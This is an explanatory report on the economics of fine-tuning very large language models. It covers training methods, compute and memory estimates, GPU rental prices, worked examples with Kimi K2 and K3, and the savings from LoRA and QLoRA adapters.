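# The cost of fine-tuning very large language models and the economics of updating them often

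## What fine-tuning changes and what has to be paid for

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a comparatively small amount of new material. The resulting model is about the same size but answers differently. Law firms and software companies fine-tune general models to fit their own work, and the companies that build the largest models fine-tune them before release. Much of the appeal is that fine-tuning avoids the cost of building a model from scratch, which for a leading system is now hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

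### What training adjusts

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them. Training changes the weights. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

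Training uses text that already exists, so each prediction can be compared with the true next token. Press (2025) notes in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* that a training pass scores the predictions at every position in a passage at once, and that the cost would otherwise be prohibitive. Backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would make the real text more probable. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text.

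Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. It is the first and longest stage, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can start more training from any of them. The model a fine-tuning project starts from is its base model, whether it comes straight from pretraining or has already been fine-tuned.

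### Three ways to train a finished model further

Continued pretraining extends a model's original pretraining on a smaller scale, using unlabeled text, typically billions of tokens, from a chosen field or a recent period. A publisher of medical handbooks might train a general model on the last five years of journals. Developers rely on this to very different degrees. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that Google's medical models MedGemma and TxGemma had no continued pretraining on text, while the scientific model Intern-S1 had 5 trillion tokens of it. That is about a third of the tokens used in the entire pretraining of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

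Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the desired output. A furniture shop might collect a few hundred customer emails with its best staff's replies, and train the model until it answers in the same manner. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. Training lowers the average of −log π(y | x) over the collected pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This makes the expert's answers more probable. The number of pairs can be small. The paper cites a model that followed instructions as well as much larger ones after training on 1,000 well-chosen examples. However, the model trains only on other people's answers, while in use it continues its own text, so one mistake can lead it into a situation that no example covered, where more errors follow.

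In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An accountant's software supplier might give the model a broken spreadsheet, let it try the repair a dozen times, and reward the attempts that make the columns add up. The goal is now to raise the average of r(x, y), where r is the score and y is an answer that the model itself has just produced. Jiang and colleagues derive supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model is rewarded only for reproducing the example exactly.

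The source of the training material matters a good deal in practice, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its whole survey of the field around whether that material comes from outside the model or from the model's own attempts, called rollouts. Outside examples can show a model things it would rarely produce unaided. Rollouts expose the mistakes the model actually makes, but if every attempt at a task fails, there is no success to reinforce. Developers therefore commonly train a model on examples first and score its attempts afterwards.

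Some writers use "fine-tuning" to mean only supervised fine-tuning. The wider sense, which covers all three methods, is more useful for counting costs. Each method can be done through full fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, or by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the original weights stay fixed.

### Facts, behaviour and skill

The method for updating a model depends largely on the reason for the update. A tax assistant needs new facts when the law changes. A furniture shop wants new behaviour, such as a different tone or format, or asking the customer a question when an order is unclear. A spreadsheet supplier wants a new skill, so that the model can do a task it used to fail at. Developers usually use continued pretraining to add facts, supervised fine-tuning to change behaviour and reinforcement learning to teach skills, though they also use reinforcement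 learning on people's ratings to shape behaviour.

Continued pretraining can update a model's facts without starting again from scratch. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of repeated training, calls it the more practical way to refresh knowledge when computation is limited. But new training can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge, and *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) suggests repeating the task-specific training after each refresh of the facts to preserve the model's expertise. Updating the facts may therefore mean paying for both continued pretraining and task-specific training.

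The best evidence on how well fine-tuning teaches style and facts comes from a 2025 paper, *From Style to Facts*, in which Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. To test style, they rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, from formal to sarcastic, and trained a separate model on 500 to 700 conversations in each. Another model then matched the answers to their tones with 96.3% accuracy. To test facts, they trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, all later than anything in Gemini's training data. The fine-tuned models correctly answered 11% of questions about the articles.

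That result doesn't rule out teaching facts this way, because the two tasks differed in more than whether they taught facts or tone. A tone contains very little information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on conversations, whereas the fact models were trained on articles and tested with exam questions. So the same researchers ran nearly 4,000 more experiments that varied these factors one at a time. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and numbers were harder to retain than categories. Whether the information concerned the real world or a character for the model to play made no significant difference. On this evidence, the pairing of reasons with methods is a rule of thumb about the quantity and form of the material. The researchers used small datasets, mostly 10,000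 to 100,000 tokens, and expect training on far more text to behave differently.

Continued pretraining is a poor fit for a firm with only a few hundred pages of its own documents. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft had a language model turn such documents into a large set of instructions and answers, then used ordinary supervised training. They report better recall of the facts and less forgetting than with continued pretraining. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) cautions that after training on question-and-answer pairs, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the knowledge or only the expected form of an answer. If the model lacks only facts, the firm may be able to skip training and have software fetch the relevant documents for each question.

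Large projects tend to combine several kinds of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a code editor, turned the Chinese general-purpose model Kimi K2.5 into a specialized coding model. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a mix dominated by code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on chosen coding tasks, and finally used reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks that resembled its customers' work. To test whether the continued pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of it, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The better the model had become at predicting code, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning. Three runs on a model of 30 billion parameters are weak evidence about one more than thirty times larger, but they suggest that knowledge gained in continued pretraining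 makes the final model more skilled.

The same project shows that the categories overlap. Cursor rewarded correct code, good coding style and clear communication, and penalized the model for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If it only improved reliability, the average attempt would get better but the best of many attempts would not. Cursor saw both improve, which is evidence that the model gained new skills, at least in programming.

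### Total and active parameters

A model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by its active parameters, which are the ones used to process any one token. In a dense model the two are the same, because every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them.

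*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, a small model of this type, as its worked example. The model has 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and each layer has eight experts, two of which handle any given token. If s is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is the number belonging to one expert, both in billions and added up over all layers, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13. Each expert therefore has about 5.7 billion parameters, and the shared part has only about 1.7 billion.

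Recent models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active. Its router chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to the developer's model card, *Kimi K3*. Both are very large models, meaning they have at least several hundred billion parameters in total. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of active parameters, but memory has to hold all the parameters because the router may choose any expert for the next token. A trillion-parameter model can therefore require a moderate amount of computation but an enormous amount of memory.

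### Who holds the weights

All the Kimi models just mentioned are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, because developers usually keep the training data and code private, and a licence may restrict how people use the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it however they like, on chips they buy or rent.

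Developers of closed models keep the parameters, but some sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the costs are divided. The customer pays to clean its data, then uploads it. The provider pays for the computation and charges a fine-tuning fee, typically based on the volume of data. The resulting model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer pays another fee for each use. Preparing the data can be the slow part. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, a team of lawyers, subject experts and AI engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions.

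### The items on the bill

Fine-tuning involves the same costs whoever pays for it. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP (operations on decimal numbers) and usually rent the chips that do it by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip for one hour. The chips must hold the parameters and the working figures of the training process in memory at the same time, so a project may need more chips to get enough memory than to get enough speed. Data cost money to write, collect and clean, and for reinforcement learning someone also has to build the tasks and the means of scoring them. Staff choose the base model, prepare the runs and find out why some fail. Testing is needed to check that the new version does what its makers intended and has lost nothing that users depend on. Serving the model then occupies chips for as long as people use it.

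A quoted "cost of fine-tuning" may cover a single training run, a whole project or a later update. The cost of a run is mainly chip time. The cost of a project also includes data, staff, tests and failed runs. A later update can reuse the existing data pipelines and tests, but somebody still has to run the tests. Comparisons between small and very large models can easily mislead if one figure covers a run and the other a project.

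Later updates can come very fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of its users' interactions with the current model, turns their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the new checkpoint. Few organisations update their models nearly that often, and whether more of them could depends first on how much more it costs to update a very large model than a small one. If updates become cheap, a second question is how that affects the models themselves, who can change them, and whether safety tests of an earlier version still apply.

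## Computation and memory for small and very large models

Updating a very large model takes more arithmetic than updating a small one, but the arithmetic costs little at either size. Memory is the harder requirement to meet, because a team has to rent enough chips to hold the whole model before it can start training.

### The arithmetic of one token

Nearly all of a language model's computation consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. For each token, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The forward pass, which is the only computation needed to answer questions, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters.

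Training adds a backward pass, called backpropagation, which works through the layers in reverse. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a coding model, explains why this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. At each layer, the chip calculates two sets of gradients, which measure how a small change in a number would affect the model's error. The training program uses the gradients for the layer's parameters to adjust those parameters, and the chip uses the gradients for the layer's inputs to calculate the gradients of the layer before. Each set takes another 2N FLOP per token, which brings the total, including the forward pass, to 6N.

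For a run of D tokens, the training computation C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

D counts every pass over the data, so training three times on the same 10 million tokens makes D 30 million. The rule dates from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which applied it to dense models, where N covers almost all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, N covers only the active parameters. Figures from different sources may not be directly comparable because sources count operations differently. Press, for example, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the figures.

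### From FLOP to dollars

Chip time is the number of FLOP divided by the speed a chip sustains during training. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely rented chip, at about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains that speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into the 6ND operations. A round assumption of 400 trillion useful FLOP per second implies utilisation of about 40%.

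Two large training runs suggest that the assumed speed is perhaps 10 to 20% too high, which is a small error beside the others in this kind of estimate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 3.68 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each of 1,024 H100s while training DeepSeek-V3 with Nvidia's Megatron Core software. That run used 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's rated speed, so utilisation was under 20% of the higher rating. In DeepSeek's own run, the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million GPU-hours, cited by Press, gives about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU.

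Rental prices are less settled. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A price of $3 lies between the two, but it would have been far too low three years earlier. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and fell to about $2.80 by late 2025.

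Under these assumptions, fine-tuning a dense model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens costs $10. This is a generous amount of text for fine-tuning, equal to about 750 novels. The job requires 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes one chip 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The same calculation for three larger models gives the following results.

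| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP | GPU-hours | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10^18 | 3.3 | $10 |
| Dense 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 4.2 × 10^19 | 29 | $88 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10^19 | 13 | $40 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.2 × 10^19 | 43 | $130 |

The cost of other jobs scales with the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, at about $12.50 per billion parameters per billion tokens. These figures cover only the computation for one successful training run and exclude data, staff and tests.

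Kimi K2, the predecessor of the K2.5 model that Cursor used, has fifteen times as many parameters as the dense 70B model but takes less than half as much computation per token to train. Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters and takes only about 1.5 times as much computation. Computation doesn't rise in proportion to size because both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes small-scale experiments in which models kept improving as the company added experts and held the number of active parameters constant. A model that used one expert in 48 needed 1.69 times less training computation to reach the same accuracy of prediction as one that used one in 8. Moonshot chose one in 48 for K2, and K3 uses one in 56. This choice reduces computation, but anyone who later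 trains the model needs enough memory for all the experts.

The price of $130 for K3 also assumes H100s, but the teams that have trained K3 so far used newer Nvidia chips, which have much more memory and are faster but more expensive. The Megatron Core engineers reached 1.23 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip on the GB300. At that rate, the K3 job takes about 14 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300, essentially the same chip in a different kind of server, at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. The job would then cost about $150, so switching chips barely changes the cost of the arithmetic.

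But prices for the newer chips are much less certain than for the H100. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for the slightly older B200, while SemiAnalysis lists it at $3.68 in April 2026. The two sources measure prices differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the price rose. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Any dollar figure for K3 could be wrong by a factor of two or three within a year.

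### What the rule leaves out

The 6ND rule counts only multiplication by parameters. A model also compares each token with the earlier tokens in the text, an operation called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *CWM* derives this extra computation as 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L is the number of layers.

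K2 has a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. For texts of 4,096 tokens, the length used in most of its pretraining, the formula adds 5 or 6% to the rule's result. At 32,000 tokens it adds more than 40%, and at 128,000 it nearly triples the total. Attention requires as much computation as everything else combined at roughly 75,000 tokens, or nearer 50,000 for a small dense model of about 7 billion parameters. The difference is negligible for a furniture shop training on customer emails, but it matters for a company training on complete records of a coding agent's work, which can run to hundreds of pages.

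The formula's estimate may even be too low for K2, whose attention layers are wider than the formula assumes. *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the number of attention heads, the parallel units that make these comparisons, would add 83% to the arithmetic of running the model on a text of 128,000 tokens, which implies that the existing heads already account for about 83% of that arithmetic. Moonshot has since changed the design in K3, which has 93 layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 69 of them as linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and so needs the same amount of arithmetic for each token however long the text is. Only the other 24 layers need more arithmetic per token as the text grows. By the same formula, attention in K3 would need as much arithmetic as the rest of the model only when the text reached several hundred thousand tokens.

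Training also involves some arithmetic that the rule doesn't count. A chip normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass because backpropagation needs them. If memory is short, engineers can have the chip discard some of these results and recalculate them later. Moonshot did this in K2 for several operations that take little compute and for one of the larger multiplications inside each expert.

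A small customer will probably get lower utilisation than the teams behind the figures above, which ran for weeks on a thousand or more chips and tuned their software to one model. With a mixture-of-experts model, chips that hold different experts must constantly exchange tokens, and if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others stand idle. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, every price in the table would be four times as high, though the price for K3 would still be only $520.

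Failed runs can cost more than that, although the amount is hard to estimate in advance. A run can fail when training becomes unstable. In a trial on a 53-billion-parameter model, Moonshot saw attention scores climb past 1,000, a level that usually leads to sudden jumps in error and occasionally ruins the run. The company added a step that rescales the responsible weights, and its K2 model then completed pretraining without such a jump.

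Other failures are hard to notice. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe one at Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning of large open-weight models. During reinforcement learning, one copy of the model attempts tasks while another learns from the attempts, and the software regularly sends the new weights from the second copy to the first. To save time, the program running the first copy multiplied two sets of K3's weights together when it loaded them and stored the product, but it kept using the old product after each transfer. The attempts therefore came from a mixture of new and outdated weights, and no error message appeared. A team that notices such a fault late has to pay for the whole run a second time.

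The cost of a final training run can therefore differ widely from total spending. For developers such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the research group Epoch AI compares the estimated cost of final training runs with reported spending on computation. The same distinction matters in fine-tuning, on a smaller scale. A team that needs ten runs on K3 to find a good setting, at $130 of arithmetic each, spends $1,300 in total.

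### How far this is from pretraining

The same rule applies to pretraining. K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 155,000 times the compute of the example job. At the table's speed and price, it comes to about 2.1 million GPU-hours and $6.2 million.

That difference comes entirely from the number of tokens. Fine-tuning every parameter takes as much computation per token as pretraining, because the chip does the same forward and backward passes. K2 processed 67 million tokens per weight update during pretraining, so at that rate the entire example job would supply enough tokens for only one and a half updates.

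The $6.2 million figure is well below the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for building a leading system. K2 is probably smaller than the leading closed models, and the calculation covers only the final run. It leaves out earlier experiments, staff and later stages of training, as the table does for fine-tuning.

Continued pretraining falls between the two extremes, and its cost depends on how much text the developer uses. Ten billion tokens would cost about $4,000 on K2 and $13,000 on K3. The last phase of K2's own pretraining, in which Moonshot lowered the learning rate and introduced longer texts, used 460 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $184,000 by the simple rule. Five trillion tokens, the amount that the scientific model Intern-S1 received, would cost about $2 million on a model with K2's active parameters. Fine-tuning is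 therefore cheap for a few hundred million tokens, but that description becomes increasingly doubtful for larger amounts.

### Bytes per parameter

Retraining Kimi K3 requires a lot of memory, so $130 is not enough to do it, despite what the table might suggest. A chip can't do arithmetic on parameters it has no room for, and a large batch of tokens will use nearly all the experts, so training needs several numbers in memory for every parameter of the model.

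Feng and Bertoncini list what Applied Compute stores when it trains all of K3's parameters. The first item is the weights, which the chips use for the forward and backward passes. Each weight is a 16-bit number in the bf16 format and takes 2 bytes.

The program also keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, or 4 bytes each. A bf16 number is accurate to only two or three decimal digits, and the change to a weight in one training step is usually too small for that precision to capture. If the program added the change directly to the 16-bit weight, rounding would often erase it. The program instead adds it to the master copy, where small changes can build up, and then rounds the result to get new 16-bit weights.

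The optimizer, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight, needs two more numbers for each weight. Applied Compute uses Adam, a common optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. The first average determines the direction of the change, and the second makes the steps smaller where the gradients have been large. These averages, called moments, take 2 bytes each, so they add 4 bytes per weight.

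Finally, the gradients are accumulated in 32 bits before the update, which takes another 4 bytes. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. Other recipes give somewhat different totals. Keeping both moments in 32 bits would raise the figure to 18. Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot used for K2 and recommends for fine-tuning it, needs less memory because it keeps one running average instead of two.

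The table below compares the four models at 14 bytes per parameter. The last column shows how many chips would be needed if everything had to fit in their memory. It assumes 270 GB per chip, the usable amount Feng and Bertoncini give for a B300.

| Model | Weights alone (2 bytes) | Everything (14 bytes) | 270 GB chips to hold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B | 16 GB | 112 GB | 1 |
| Dense 70B | 140 GB | 980 GB | 4 |
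| Kimi K2 | 2.1 TB | 14.6 TB | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 TB | 39.2 TB | 146 |

K3 needs 13 times as much arithmetic per token as the 8B model and 350 times as much memory. K2 needs less arithmetic than the dense 70B model but about fifteen times as much memory.

The 8B model takes up about 112 GB in all, so it fits on a single B300 with more than half the memory to spare. It can also train on an 80 GB H100 if the program keeps only the 16 GB of weights on the chip and the other 96 GB in the server's ordinary memory.

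### Fitting Kimi K3 onto rented servers

Applied Compute uses the same arrangement for K3. The 16-bit weights stay on the chips and fill about 21 B300s by themselves. The master copy, the moments and the gradient buffer, which together take 12 bytes per parameter, go into the memory of the servers that hold the chips. This memory is slower but cheaper, and the program uses its contents only once per update rather than once per token.

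The 21 chips are still only a lower limit, since they leave no room for the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Activations grow with the amount of text processed at once, not with the number of parameters. K3 needs a lot of memory for them because every token goes to 16 experts. With about 100,000 tokens on a chip, one simple function inside the experts processes 1.6 million rows of 3,072 numbers. The standard software saved six 32-bit copies of that block for backpropagation, which took up more than 100 GB, over a third of the chip's memory. Feng and Bertoncini's team wrote a version that saves only the function's input, in 16 bits, and recalculates the rest in small pieces when needed. It uses a sixth of the memory and frees about 90 GB per chip, but requires a little extra arithmetic.

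Their other change reduced the memory needed on the servers. The program used to copy all the gradients from the chips to the servers and then update all the weights, so the servers needed room for a complete set of gradients. Adam updates each parameter independently, so the program now sends the gradients in chunks and updates one chunk while the next is on its way. This saves almost 4 of the 12 bytes per parameter. Feng and Bertoncini report that the two changes together cut the number of chips per training replica (the group that holds one complete copy of the model in training) by about 40%, with little loss of speed.

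Saving ordinary memory reduces the number of AI chips needed because cloud companies rent the two out together. Moonshot trained K2 on servers that each had eight chips and 2 TB of ordinary memory. On servers like these, K3's 12 bytes per parameter, or 33.6 TB, would take 17 servers with 136 chips, even if the training needed fewer. At 8 bytes per parameter, it would take 12 servers with 96 chips. Servers with more memory would lower both chip counts. Feng and Bertoncini don't say how many chips Applied Compute uses, but a cluster of about this size is a reasonable guess for full fine-tuning of K3.

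On such a cluster, saving the result of the 100-million-token job would take much longer than the computation. At $10.85 per chip per hour, 96 B300s cost just over $1,000 an hour. If they ran as fast as the Megatron Core engineers' chips, they would finish the job in about nine minutes. A full checkpoint of K3 is about 28 TB, or 10 bytes per parameter, which is enough for the weights, the master copy and the moments. Feng and Bertoncini measured a top speed of 5 to 6 GB per second when writing to shared storage, so one save would take 75 to 90 minutes.

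Changing how the servers write files shortened the save time. Linux normally keeps a copy of recently written data in memory in case a program needs to read it again soon, which is useless for a checkpoint and slows the writing down. Skipping that step made saving 2.2 times faster on one storage system and 4.4 times faster on another. Even so, a save would take at least a quarter of an hour. A team that wants only the finished model can store just the 5.6 TB of weights, but then it can't resume training exactly where it stopped, and a crash in a long run would lose all progress since the last full checkpoint.

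The same imbalance appears with K2 on older chips. Moonshot spreads one copy of the model over 256 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. The weights and the gradient buffer take up about 6 TB of chip memory. The company can add more groups of 256 when they are available, or move part of the optimizer's data into the servers' memory when they aren't. At $3 per chip-hour, one group would cost $768 an hour, and the $40 job would take just over three minutes at the assumed speed. Moonshot designed this arrangement for pretraining. A team that only wanted to fine-tune K2 could use fewer chips and work more slowly, but it would still need several servers to do $40 worth of computation.

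Running K3 takes less hardware than training it. Moonshot released the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, and in this form the model fits on one server of B300s and runs well on two. A 16-bit version needs four servers. *Kimi K3* recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them for serving many users efficiently.

The 4-bit version is also useful in training, because reinforcement learning needs a running copy of the model to make the attempts. The risk is that a compressed copy might behave differently from the 16-bit copy that learns from those attempts. Feng and Bertoncini compared the probabilities that the two copies assigned to the same text and found that they differed no more than when the running copy was also 16-bit. They think this is because only 47% of the parameters K3 uses for a token are in 4 bits. In GLM 5.2, another popular open-weight model, about 97% are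 in low precision, so the result may not carry over.

A public test run cost far more than the 6ND rule alone would suggest. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with 64 GB300s for 12 hours. That is 768 GPU-hours, or about $8,300 at the B300 price. The team trained only a LoRA adapter, which avoids most of the 14 bytes because the original weights need no gradients or optimizer data, but all the original weights still had to be in memory. The program that generated answers used up to 225 of the 277 GiB on each chip and the training program used about 155, so the two had to take turns. In 12 hours the model produced 3,840 answers of at most 4,096 tokens each, or under 16 million tokens in total. By the 6ND rule, training on them required about two GPU-hours.

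Most of the other 766 went on making the attempts, which is slow, moving programs in and out of memory, and running tests. The run was a launch-day demonstration that the software worked, and nobody had tuned it for cost. It raised the model's score on a well-known mathematics competition from 13 to 23 out of 30 problems.

Cost per token or per hour may also exaggerate the disadvantage of very large models, because they can learn a task in fewer steps. Applied Compute trained K3 as a coding agent on a long and difficult task. After 50 steps, which took less than a day, it matched the performance a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. Feng and Bertoncini say they see this pattern generally, but they publish no figures for other tasks, and their company sells the service. If the pattern holds, a team that can get the chips may need them for less time.

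A firm that updates K3 once a month would need about a hundred chips for an hour or two and none between updates, which is an awkward order for a cloud company to fill. A provider that keeps the model loaded can serve many such customers in turn and divide the cost of the cluster among them.

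## Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

Customers can share a loaded model much more easily if each trains only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA saves about a third of the arithmetic and most of the memory needed for full fine-tuning. It also seems to teach a model as much as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, although nearly all the direct comparisons used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

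### Two thin matrices

Most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every entry in a matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping W fixed and learning the change to it as the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the adapter's rank, is usually small. A reduces the k incoming numbers to r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers, which the program adds to W's output. At rank 1, the adapter can respond to only one pattern in the input and shift the output along only one direction. Each additional rank adds another pattern and another direction.

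A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models of about 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter matrices B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as in the original matrix. At rank 1, it adjusts 8,192.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so a model with a new adapter behaves exactly like the original. The constant α, often 32, scales the adapter's contribution. Dividing α by r keeps the first training step about the same size at every rank, because BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces that change by the same amount on average. A team can therefore change the rank without searching again for a good learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

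Adapters take up a larger share of a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts consist of many small matrices. In Kimi K3, each matrix measures about 3,584 by 3,072, and a rank-32 adapter for it has 1.9% as many parameters as the matrix. In the K3 test run, LMSYS roughly halved that share by using one of the adapter's two thin matrices for all 896 experts in a layer. By a rough count from the model's dimensions, the full adapter still had about 24 billion parameters, three times as many as an 8B model.

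### A third less arithmetic

For a square matrix with N rows, the forward and backward passes take 3N² multiply-adds per token: N² for the forward pass and N² for each of the two sets of gradients in the backward pass.

With an adapter, the chip can skip the gradients of W, because W doesn't change. It still needs the gradients of the inputs to reach the adapters in earlier layers, so 2N² remains. At rank R, each thin matrix has NR numbers and takes 3NR multiply-adds for its own forward and backward passes. The total, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* derives it, is

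2N² + 6NR, compared with 3N².

The ratio is 2/3 + 2R/N. For the matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256.

Hu and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller saving when they trained GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters. Each chip processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token. Even a saving of a full third would cut only about $40 from the $130 of chip rent for training K3 on 100 million tokens.

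### Far less memory

A 16-bit weight that stays fixed during training takes 2 bytes of memory, instead of the 14 bytes per weight that full fine-tuning needs. Only the adapter's parameters need all 14. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is almost exactly the size of the weights.

Training an adapter for K3 would take about 5.9 TB of memory, excluding activations, instead of the 39.2 TB needed to train the whole model. That would fit on 22 chips with 270 GB each instead of 146. Applied Compute uses a similar amount of chip memory for full fine-tuning, but only by putting at least 22 TB of data in the servers' ordinary memory, where the adapter would need 0.3 TB. At the storage speed Applied Compute measured, saving the adapter and its optimizer data would take about 45 seconds, while saving a full checkpoint takes 75 to 90 minutes.

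Once the optimizer data is gone, the fixed weights take up nearly all the remaining memory, and engineers can compress them. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained adapters on top of weights stored in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 possible values. Ordinary training can't work with such coarse weights, because rounding would erase nearly every update. Fixed weights receive no updates, so they only have to be accurate enough to calculate with.

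QLoRA splits the model's weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero, because the weights of a trained model roughly follow a bell curve and most are small. Storing the largest value for each block would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses these values too, reducing the addition to about an eighth of a bit. When a layer runs, the chip converts its weights back to 16 bits for the multiplication. Gradients pass through the converted weights to the adapter, which stays in 16 bits throughout.

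QLoRA, which trains a small adapter on top of a model stored in 4-bit weights, reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one chip. On models of a few billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality relative to 16-bit full fine-tuning. They also found that shrinking the adapter saves little more memory, because the 4-bit weights of a 7B model took up 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB.

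Teams now use the same approach on models more than ten times larger. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes reinforcement learning on a 4-bit copy of the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, using one server of eight B200 chips for training and another for generating rollouts. According to xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, SphereLab's Orbit software is supposed to fit the whole process for a trillion-parameter model on one such server.

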